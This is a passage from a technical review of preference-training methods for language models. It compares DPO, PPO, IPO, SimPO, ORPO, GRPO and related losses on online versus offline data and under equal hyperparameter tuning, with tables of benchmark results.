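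*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) later compared DPO with SimPO, another offline loss, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. In the training pairs, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. DPO raised the average of 11 benchmark scores from 57.2 to 63.4, and SimPO, tried with four hyperparameter settings, raised it to 62.4. AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4, accounts for about 0.7 points of that one-point difference. According to the study, the Tülu 3 developers had also found slightly smaller gains with SimPO.

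Some developers now combine reinforcement learning and preference training instead of choosing between them. Zeng and colleagues describe how DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. DeepSeek first used GRPO, rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. It then added supervised and preference-based training, because a model trained only on those rewards mixed languages and wrote poorly. Each method then gets feedback that suits it, so which one performs better on identical data matters less.

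PPO always trained on its own samples, so in the tests marked "offline" below, the source of the data changed along with the algorithm.

| Study and task | Data | Tuning | DPO's sampling | Judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, sentiment | Pairs labelled by a classifier | Four settings of β or target KL for each method | Offline | The same classifier | DPO ahead |
| Rafailov and colleagues, summarization | Human preferences on Reddit summaries | DPO's β barely tuned | Offline | GPT-4 and people | DPO ahead, 61% to 57% |
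| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | HH-RLHF | No working PPO model | Offline | GPT-4 | DPO level with best-of-128 or better |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | HH-RLHF | PPO studied closely, DPO lightly | Offline and iterative | GPT-4, people and a reward model | PPO ahead |
| Xu and colleagues, safety | SafeRLHF | As for dialogue | Offline and iterative | The dataset's evaluation models | PPO ahead on all pairs, DPO on the most filtered |
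| Xu and colleagues, code | APPS and CodeContests | As for dialogue | Offline and iterative | Test cases | PPO far ahead at 34 billion parameters |
| Ivison and colleagues | Five matched preference datasets | Pilot sweeps for both | Offline | 11 benchmarks | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| Spangher and colleagues | Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF | Three hyperparameters for each method | Online | A 7-billion-parameter model | DPO ahead by 10 or 11 points |

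## Experiments that keep the loss and change the data

When PPO beats DPO, the cause could be the loss, the responses in the training data, or PPO's other components, such as the critic. Training with the same loss on two sources of data removes most of this ambiguity. If DPO does better on fresh samples from the model than on stored pairs, the difference must come from the data or how the model sampled the responses.

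These experiments leave some ambiguity because people cannot label responses as fast as a model writes them, so online training needs a learned model or an answer checker to pick the winners. Changing the data can also move the optimum. Under Bradley-Terry, with full coverage and a policy that can represent any distribution, DPO has the same optimum whichever pairs people compare, but IPO's optimum depends on how often each response beats the others in the data. In the three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a KL penalty of strength 0.1, IPO's optimum is (0.03, 0.18, 0.79) if the pairs come from the reference policy and (0.04, 0.13, 0.83) if they come from the current policy. The difference is small, but online and offline IPO would not tie exactly even in theory.

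### IPO on stored and on fresh pairs

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss to compare online and offline training, partly because PPO has no obvious offline version. It applied the same procedure to four sets of human preferences: OpenAI's summarization data, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's dialogue data, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

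1. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model learned to predict the human choices. This "golden" model then relabelled every pair and took the place of human raters.
2. In the offline run, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. In the online run, a second preference model with 770 million parameters, the proxy, first learned from the same relabelled pairs. The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked a winner, and the policy trained on that pair.
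4. The golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong policy.

The online run therefore had no preference data that the offline run lacked. Both started from the same SFT model.

A policy's win rate usually rises as it moves away from the SFT model, then falls once it starts to exploit errors in the proxy or the dataset. The result of comparing two final checkpoints could therefore depend on when training stopped. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate of many checkpoints against their KL divergence from the SFT model. At the same divergence, online policies generally had higher win rates than offline ones, and the best online checkpoint was better on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

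Tuning doesn't explain this result, because the offline curves combine runs with different learning rates, KL penalties and training lengths, while the online curves come from one setting, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization task. For replication, the correct IPO loss is the one in the study's appendix, where the target margin is $1/(2\beta)$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The main text gives $\beta/2$, which would make a larger $\beta$ weaken the penalty.

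A more serious limitation is that the ground truth was a learned preference model. The proxy was a smaller network of the same family, so the golden model's choices may have been easier for it to learn than human ones. This would have helped the online runs, which depended on the proxy. The evaluation prompts also came from the training data, so the study did not measure how well either method generalizes to new prompts.

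### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues first tested coverage as an explanation. An online policy changes as it trains, so it produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. They saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 at their standard settings, and trained a new policy offline on those pairs. When the pairs were kept in their original order, the new run reproduced the online one almost exactly, as expected, since it started from the same weights and made the same updates. A policy trained on the pairs in random order did little better than one trained on the ordinary dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. Light shuffling did no harm on any dataset, so the pairs can be slightly out of date.

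The next experiment tested whether the stored responses were too poor. The finished online policies wrote both responses in every pair, and the golden model labeled them. Offline training on these better responses produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model. In exact theory, offline IPO on these samples would have returned the same strong policy, given the same labels, if the online policy had converged and every response had some chance of appearing in the data.

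Poor coverage of a different kind could explain this failure. If a strong policy wrote both responses in every pair, the data never compare its responses with the ordinary ones that the SFT model writes, so the loss does not directly make the ordinary ones less likely. Tang and colleagues also suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes data that cover every response. In another of their tests, pairs of one SFT response and one from an online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairs from online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps, which fits this explanation. The original dataset was also hard to beat, and its responses resembled the SFT model's because the SFT model had trained on them.

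The third hypothesis concerned how accurately a policy classifies responses. IPO and DPO both train a policy to distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one, so a policy that does this more accurately might write better responses. Offline policies correctly classified 60% to 70% of the stored pairs and online policies less than 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. The proxy preference models were more accurate than the policies, at 70% to 90% on their training data, but they took both responses as input together, while a policy scores each one separately.

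Online training keeps replacing the pairs the policy must classify, which may be why the policy's accuracy on the stored pairs never rises. Offline training can raise accuracy unhelpfully, by making chosen responses less likely and rejected ones less likely still. The probability of chosen responses fell in every run, most sharply in the offline ones. Tang and colleagues also found that no policy classified pairs of its own samples better than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy would classify every pair correctly, so all these policies were probably far from optimal.

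To test whether contrastive losses caused the gap between online and offline training, they replaced IPO with ordinary supervised training on the winner of each pair. The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena. But this time offline training on the shuffled recording did about as well as online training, so coverage could account for the gap. The order of the pairs hardly mattered for supervised training, although it had mattered for IPO. This may be because supervised training pulls the policy toward the winner however unlikely the policy is to generate it, while IPO can widen the margin between two responses that the policy almost never generates.

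The last hypothesis was that larger policies would close the gap. Tang and colleagues trained policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters with the same proxy. As the policies grew, the gap between ordinary offline training and online training shrank slowly, while the gap between the shuffled recording and online training shrank much faster on two of the three datasets for which they report this comparison. Coverage therefore seems to explain more of the difference in larger models, which weakens the case against it from the 770-million-parameter runs.

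### Two accounts based on coverage

The replay experiment is compatible with Song and colleagues' theory because Tang and colleagues tested a different kind of coverage. Their shuffled recording contains the responses that one online run produced. The guarantee for DPO in *The Importance of Online Data* requires the data distribution to cover every policy the model could represent, which 128,000 pairs cannot do.

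Song and colleagues tested their account more directly with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples. These samples are unlabeled, so they contain no preference information and can only limit the policy's drift. The 2024 experiments used Pythia models on Reddit summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
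|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO while staying much closer to the reference policy, so some of the benefit of online training seems to come from controlling drift. HyPO still scored below published results for PPO on the same task. Training only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

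Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when fresh samples matter. They kept the algorithm fixed and varied how many responses it sampled each time it refreshed its data. When it sampled more, more updates used responses from an outdated policy. They also designed rewards that depended only on a response's length, which let them control how far the best responses were from the reference policy's usual ones.

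When the reward favored the shortest possible response, which the reference policy rarely wrote, PPO learned faster and performed better with fresher samples. When the reward favored the average length in the data, about 203, freshness made almost no difference. A third test rewarded short responses but used preference data with an artificially skewed length distribution, and fresher samples helped too. Experiments with REINFORCE and a form of weighted imitation gave similar results. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model trained to imitate human preferences, fresher samples also led to higher rewards.

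Tajwar and colleagues distinguish training on old samples from training repeatedly on the same ones. PPO could make eight updates on the same samples without doing noticeably worse, probably because its objective is clipped. Imitating the best of several samples worked better with two updates per sample but got worse with many more. A developer who cannot sample constantly may therefore be able to reuse responses to some extent, depending on the algorithm.

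### Learning to judge and learning to write

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, looked for a different explanation of online training's advantage. Online training often gets its labels from a reward model trained on the same pairs as offline training. Neither the reward model nor sampling from the policy can add information about human preferences that the pairs did not contain. The paper first proves that online training has no advantage in an idealized setting.

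Their simplest theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which favors spreading probability over many responses. Any policy $\pi$ defines a reward, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Suppose that the reward model can express exactly the rewards of this form that come from policies the model can represent. Fitting it to the pairs then selects $\log \hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$, and offline training on the same pairs would select $\hat\pi$ itself. Reinforcement learning next maximizes

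$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)] + \mathbb{H}(\pi)$$

where $\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy. The optimum is proportional to $e^{\log \hat\pi} = \hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that offline training had already found.

The theorem assumes exact optimization and matching sets of rewards, but makes no assumption about coverage or the number of pairs. A second theorem extends it to DPO with a reference policy and $\beta = 1$, if the network can represent the best policies both with and without the reference term. The proofs assume for simplicity that each loss has a single minimizer. If there are several, as when the data omit a response, the two methods may choose different ones. Real reward models satisfy the matching condition only roughly, since they share the policy's architecture except for the last layer.

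Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both offline and online training of Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. For online training, the policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. They sampled once before training instead of continually, so this is closer to one round of iterative DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's at every dataset size they tried. A second epoch of offline training did not close the gap. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same human labels.

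They considered several explanations before proposing their own:

- **Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** They object that the labels add no information. This is correct, but it does not rule out that gradient descent makes better use of the same information on some samples than on others.
- **DPO regularizes badly.** This is the explanation behind HyPO. They consider it incomplete, because HyPO did not match fully online methods and because their online and offline runs used the same regularizer.
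- **Online training is easier to optimize.** If extra samples made the search easier, more prompts should help. They added prompts from the 117,000-example SFT dataset to the original 93,000, and the win rate barely changed.
- **Reward models can use more varied data.** They made a narrow dataset from SFT samples with GPT-4o's labels. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy.
- **Reward models generalize better.** A standard reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, both on held-out pairs and when choosing the best of many new samples. They accept this finding but argue that it needs an explanation, since both models start from the same checkpoint and train on the same pairs.

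The experiment with the narrow dataset also supports a coverage explanation. When the offline pairs came from the SFT policy, one round of online DPO starting from that policy did only about as well as offline DPO, so the gap between them largely disappeared once both used responses from the same source. Sampling from the DPO policy still gave a further gain.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A simple reward function may need few comparisons to learn, even if its optimal policy is complicated. Reinforcement learning then only has to find that policy, while offline DPO must learn it directly from the pairs. Shi and colleagues' theorem about sparse rewards rests on a similar idea. As evidence that judging is easier in this task, Swamy and colleagues report that reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of its samples about as well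 as reward models of the policy's size.

The explanation predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In the first of two tests of this prediction, Swamy and colleagues limited the summaries to two words, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one point. But a coverage account would predict the same result, because there are far fewer two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a dataset covers them much more easily.

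The next experiment replaced GPT-4o's judgment with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the same order in the model's summary. A reward model would have to know the reference to score a summary, and a model that knew the reference could trivially write a good summary. Online DPO did not improve the offline policy. This is stronger evidence, because the offline pairs came from the SFT policy both here and in the experiment with GPT-4o's labels, where online DPO did bring an improvement. The main difference between the two was how hard the reward was to learn. Even so, the result might mean only that an inaccurate reward model is no use for online training, which most other explanations would also predict.

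### How much of the gap fresh samples close

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared GRPO with DPO trained on increasingly fresh data. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained separately on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary user requests, where an existing reward model scored the responses. Offline DPO sampled all its responses from the starting model. Semi-online DPO updated the response-generating model every 5, 10 or 100 training steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. Their version of GRPO did not normalize by response length.

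The first three columns below give accuracy on mathematics. The other two give results on general requests. A version of GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judges Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
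| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |
| Share of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO that online DPO closed | 114% | 133% | 85% | 136% | 76% |

Online DPO closed the whole gap and overtook GRPO on three of the five benchmarks. It closed 85% of the gap on AMC23, but each score there has a standard error of about 5 points, so the result is too noisy to count as a shortfall. GRPO's clearest remaining lead was on Arena-Hard, but when the judges for the two benchmarks were swapped, online DPO led on both. The standard errors for mathematics come from repeated sampling of answers, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

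The starting model had written the offline pairs, and the same checker or reward model had labelled them, so offline and online DPO differed mainly in whether the samples were refreshed as the policy changed. The argument that online labels add no information doesn't apply here, because a source outside the original pairs judged every new response. Semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO on mathematics even when the samples were up to 100 steps old. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless.

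Changing the loss made much less difference than refreshing the data. Lanchantin and colleagues tried one version of DPO that paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, and another that added GRPO's loss to DPO's. Neither was substantially better than ordinary DPO trained on the same kind of fresh samples.

Online DPO training often diverged suddenly until a stabilizing constant in the optimizer was raised, and updating only every 100 steps was too unstable on general requests. On mathematics, responses could become extremely short if the reference policy stayed fixed, so some runs updated it along with the policy. When the reference policy moves, a tie between online DPO and GRPO does not confirm the proof that they share an optimum.

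Fresh samples closed less of the gap in earlier tests. In Xu and colleagues' 2024 dialogue experiment, iterative DPO closed 63% of the reward gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. On CodeContests it closed only 14%. Spangher and colleagues' online DPO, by contrast, did better than PPO. Fresh samples have therefore closed most or all of the gap on mathematics and general requests, but much less of it on competition programming.

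### Five datasets and one mixture

The choice of stored pairs also matters when DPO stays offline. Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that the choice of pairs mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained eight models with DPO on five public datasets, using the same training settings throughout, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks. They then selected pairs from all five datasets to build a new one, UltraMix. The table gives the results for two of the models, which they had first fine-tuned on the Tülu SFT data.

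| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix (a dataset named after the loss) | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Among the five public datasets, the best beat the worst by 3.8 points with Llama and 2.5 with Qwen. TuluDPO was the best on all eight models, but it is also much larger than the others, so its lead may be due to its size as well as its quality.

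Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels by scoring both responses in each pair with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, it agreed with the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements are probably errors by the reward model, and others involve responses of nearly equal quality. For UltraMix, they kept pairs where the reward model agreed with the label, and also filtered by prompt quality and the chosen response's score. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and all eight models scored higher when trained on it than on TuluDPO.

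That lead is probably somewhat inflated. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, beat TuluDPO by 0.2 points with Llama and 0.9 with Qwen, and lost to it on two of the smaller models. After seeing weak results in coding, mathematics and instruction following, Djuhera and colleagues added 20,000 pairs to strengthen those areas, then evaluated the new mixture on the same benchmarks. The results still show that filtering can replace a good deal of data, but a fair estimate of the gain would need benchmarks that weren't used to choose the mixture.

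### Training in one domain and testing in another

A model trained on fresh samples can still lose skills that its training prompts leave out. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train one model on general requests and another on mathematics, then tested each on the other's task. Training on general requests alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, and on AMC23 from 23.7% to 15.0%. Training on mathematics alone slightly improved responses to general requests, raising the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, from 32.0% to 36.2%, compared with 62.8% after training on general requests.

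Mixing the two kinds of prompts in each batch avoided most of the drop in performance, with 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2. When the two kinds were used one after the other, the results depended on the order. A model trained on general requests first and mathematics second scored 54.7% on MATH-500 and 71.9% on AlpacaEval 2. With the order reversed, it reached 78.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but fell to 33.3% on MATH-500, below the starting model's score.

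Offline DPO can cause similar damage. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, training Llama on Code-Preference-Pairs raised its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 57.9% to 70.7%, the highest of any dataset. But its score fell from 55.0% to 45.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 60.4% to 53.4% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Training Qwen on the same pairs improved its programming score about as much and slightly raised its scores on the other two tests.

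## Comparisons of offline losses under equal tuning

Papers that introduce a new offline loss usually report that it beats DPO, but the comparison is often uneven. "A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO" (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice of searching many settings for the new method while running the baseline at a single default setting. Meng and colleagues (2024) say they tuned all their baselines thoroughly, and still reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. They also found that many other variants had no advantage over DPO.

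### One training recipe for eight losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose algebra links ORPO to ASFT, also compared eight offline losses in experiments that used about 651 GPU-days. They trained an SFT model from each of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations. They then trained each SFT model separately with every loss, for one pass over the 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback. For each loss, they planned to try at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They ran similar searches on Reddit summarization and, with two Qwen 2.5 models, on mathematics.

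The tuning was not perfectly equal. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried SimPO with only one learning rate and a fixed ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$, because Meng and colleagues had already tuned it on the same datasets with a similar model. The Llama runs also omitted the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO, because their results had been getting worse as the rate fell. Gorbatovski and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same benchmarks they report, which inflates every method's score a little.

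The published versions of ORPO and ASFT did not fit this recipe, because they combine supervised and preference training in one stage and have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested whether the single stage was a good idea. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B trained only on UltraFeedback.

| Configuration | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO, Arena-Hard | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT, Arena-Hard |
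|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, as published | 14.8 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT first, supervised term kept | 13.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT first, supervised term removed | 24.1 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 |

DPO scored 23.4 and 17.5 from the same SFT model, so the last version of ORPO roughly matched it. A separate SFT stage did not help ORPO while its loss still included the supervised term. Meng and colleagues also started ORPO from an SFT model, and their formula for it still included that term. This probably explains much of ORPO's poor result in their comparison on Llama 3 8B, where it scored 12.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 18.2.

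The next change was to multiply the log-odds by $\beta$. For ORPO, the preference loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]\right)$$

which is the published preference term when $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ means that the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart for longer, because the logistic function flattens out only at a larger gap. The scores at $\beta = 1$ below come from subtracting the reported gains from the final scores.

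| Task | ORPO, β = 1 | ORPO, best β | ASFT, β = 1 | ASFT, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 28.3 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 90.2 | 43.8 | 87.2 |

On summarization, a researcher who ran ASFT at $\beta = 1$ would have concluded that it barely works. Its best value there was 0.001.

### What was left of the gains over DPO

The table below shows the scores after tuning. The mathematics column is the average accuracy on six benchmarks whose answers a program can check, and the other columns are win rates.

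| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
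| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are later losses built on DPO's implicit reward. On Reddit summaries, every loss except ASFT had a win rate between 90% and 93%. With 500 test summaries, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the advantages reported for these methods often disappear, and that after tuning the methods all do about as well as DPO or worse. Meng and colleagues' 2024 results for Llama 3 8B are a useful comparison because that study also used UltraChat and UltraFeedback. The table gives each loss's score minus DPO's.

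| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, Gorbatovski and colleagues | Arena-Hard, Meng and colleagues | Arena-Hard, Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | −3.8 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| SimPO | +3.8 | +0.8 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| ORPO | −6.0 | +1.4 | −5.1 | +1.9 |

SimPO's lead over DPO shrank by more than half on both benchmarks, mostly because DPO improved. DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score was 18.2 in the earlier study and 26.8 in the later one, while SimPO's rose from 22.0 to 27.7. Some of this change may come from using Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3. The best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.003, which penalizes deviation from the reference policy very weakly.

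"Similar or worse" is slightly too strong a summary, but no method remained consistently best under equal tuning. SimPO and ORPO both scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard in the 8B runs, though the confidence intervals of about two points either way overlap. With Mistral 7B, SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score at 22.3%, well above IPO's 15.9%, but IPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

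One difference between the losses remained after tuning. In the 8B runs, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all beat APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT on both benchmarks. The four better losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning they use separate terms to raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's.

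If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, a pairwise logistic loss is $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, while a pointwise one, like ASFT's, is $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$.

| Chosen score | Rejected score | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.13 | 3.06 |

The gap is 2 in both rows, so the pairwise loss is the same. The pointwise loss is much higher in the second row because the rejected response has a positive score, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly. Pointwise training therefore also shifts the average score for each prompt, which Gorbatovski and colleagues call the prompt's bias. They prove that a pairwise loss has no gradient in that direction, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss.

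They hypothesize that removing this bias uses model capacity that could otherwise go into ranking difficult pairs. On an easy task, the model has capacity to spare, so both kinds of loss should do well. On a very hard one, neither kind should be able to rank the difficult pairs anyway. The gap should therefore appear on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They consider Reddit summarization easy, UltraFeedback with the 3B model very hard, and UltraFeedback with the 7B and 8B models intermediate.

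An experiment tested the idea on a tiny network that learned to rank pairs of numbers. One version of the data added a bias irrelevant to the ranking by raising both scores by 0.9 for about half of the prompts. Without the bias, all the losses were equally accurate at every network size. With it, pairwise losses were clearly more accurate when the network had three hidden units, but the results overlapped when it had one unit and converged when it had more than four. The pointwise losses removed more of the bias, as predicted.

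The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can produce this pattern. The evidence for language models is weaker because nobody measured difficulty separately from the results. Pairwise and pointwise losses did about equally well on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B but differed at 14B, which fits the hypothesis only if mathematics counts as very hard for the 7B model. Measurements of prompt bias in the trained Llama models agreed with the hypothesis at 8B and were mixed at 3B.

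The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses has better support than the explanation for it. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the score from AlphaPO, a loss related to SimPO, and put it into a pairwise and a pointwise loss, changing nothing else in the formula. At 14B, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on mathematics and the pointwise version 29.2%. At 7B, the averages were 29.5% and 29.2%. With a score from a different variant of DPO, the pairwise version was again ahead, by 0.9 points at 14B and 0.3 at 7B. By contrast, switching between DPO's log-ratio and ORPO's log-odds made no consistent difference.

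There are 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four. In a permutation test, the pairwise-pointwise division produced the largest difference at 8B on all four metrics tested. If the labels were arbitrary, the chance of this for any one metric would be 1 in 70, or 0.014, which is the lowest value the test can give. However, the eight losses are not a random sample of possible losses, and the metrics all come from the same trained models.

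Cal-DPO can reasonably be counted as pointwise, although its formula contains DPO's pairwise term as well as two squared terms, one for each response. At its best setting for the 8B model, $\beta = 0.0003$, the squared terms pull the scores toward about +1,667 and −1,667, and their gradients at the start of training are thousands of times larger than the pairwise term's.

### Best-case and expected performance

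A developer who can do only three or four runs may never find the settings behind these scores. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore looked at the whole range of results from each method. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a filtered part of SafeRLHF, tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, and scored its responses with a reward model. The searches took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

They compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length:

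$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\, h_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\beta\, h_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

Grouping the reference policy's terms turns the LN-DPO loss into SimPO with a different target margin for each pair, equal to $\beta$ times the reference policy's gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. LN-DPO therefore requires a larger gap from the trained policy on pairs where the reference policy already favored the chosen response.

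At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO had average reward-model scores within 0.05 points of each other, with DPO at 1.6. SimPO's responses won 51.1% of direct comparisons with DPO's and lost 47.5%. The methods differed more in their side effects. LN-DPO's responses were 16% shorter than DPO's and SimPO's were 23% shorter, and both methods stayed closer to the SFT model than DPO did.

DPO's performance dropped faster than SimPO's away from the best settings. At the 75th percentile of the settings searched, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO. Many DPO runs had learned little beyond the SFT model. Lower values of $\beta$ raised DPO's scores but made them more variable, and 0.05 was the best compromise.

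The best result and the expected result can rank two methods differently because the best result doesn't show how few settings reach it. If $F(s)$ is the share of settings that score $s$ or less, then the best of $k$ settings chosen at random scores $s$ or less with probability $F(s)^k$. Suppose that method A scores 60 with one setting in ten and 40 with the rest, while method B scores 58 with half of its settings and 50 with the other half. Method A has the higher best score, but with five random settings the expected best score is about 48.2 for A and 57.8 for B.

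| Settings tried | A's expected best score | B's expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| 30 | 59.2 | 58.0 |

A paper with an exhaustive search would rank A first, but B is the better choice for anyone who tries fewer than 22 settings. Similarly, in Gorbatovski and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score among the pairwise losses but the lowest average over its three best settings.

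| Loss | Best setting | Average of the three best |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 26.2 |

Expected performance, however, depends on the hyperparameter ranges that researchers search. Ahrabian and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, a fifty-fold range, and from 1.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. They report widening the ranges until results leveled off or became extremely variable, but a narrower range around 0.05 would have made DPO look more robust. SimPO also had more chances to produce a high maximum, because they tested 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for it and five values of $\beta$ for DPO.

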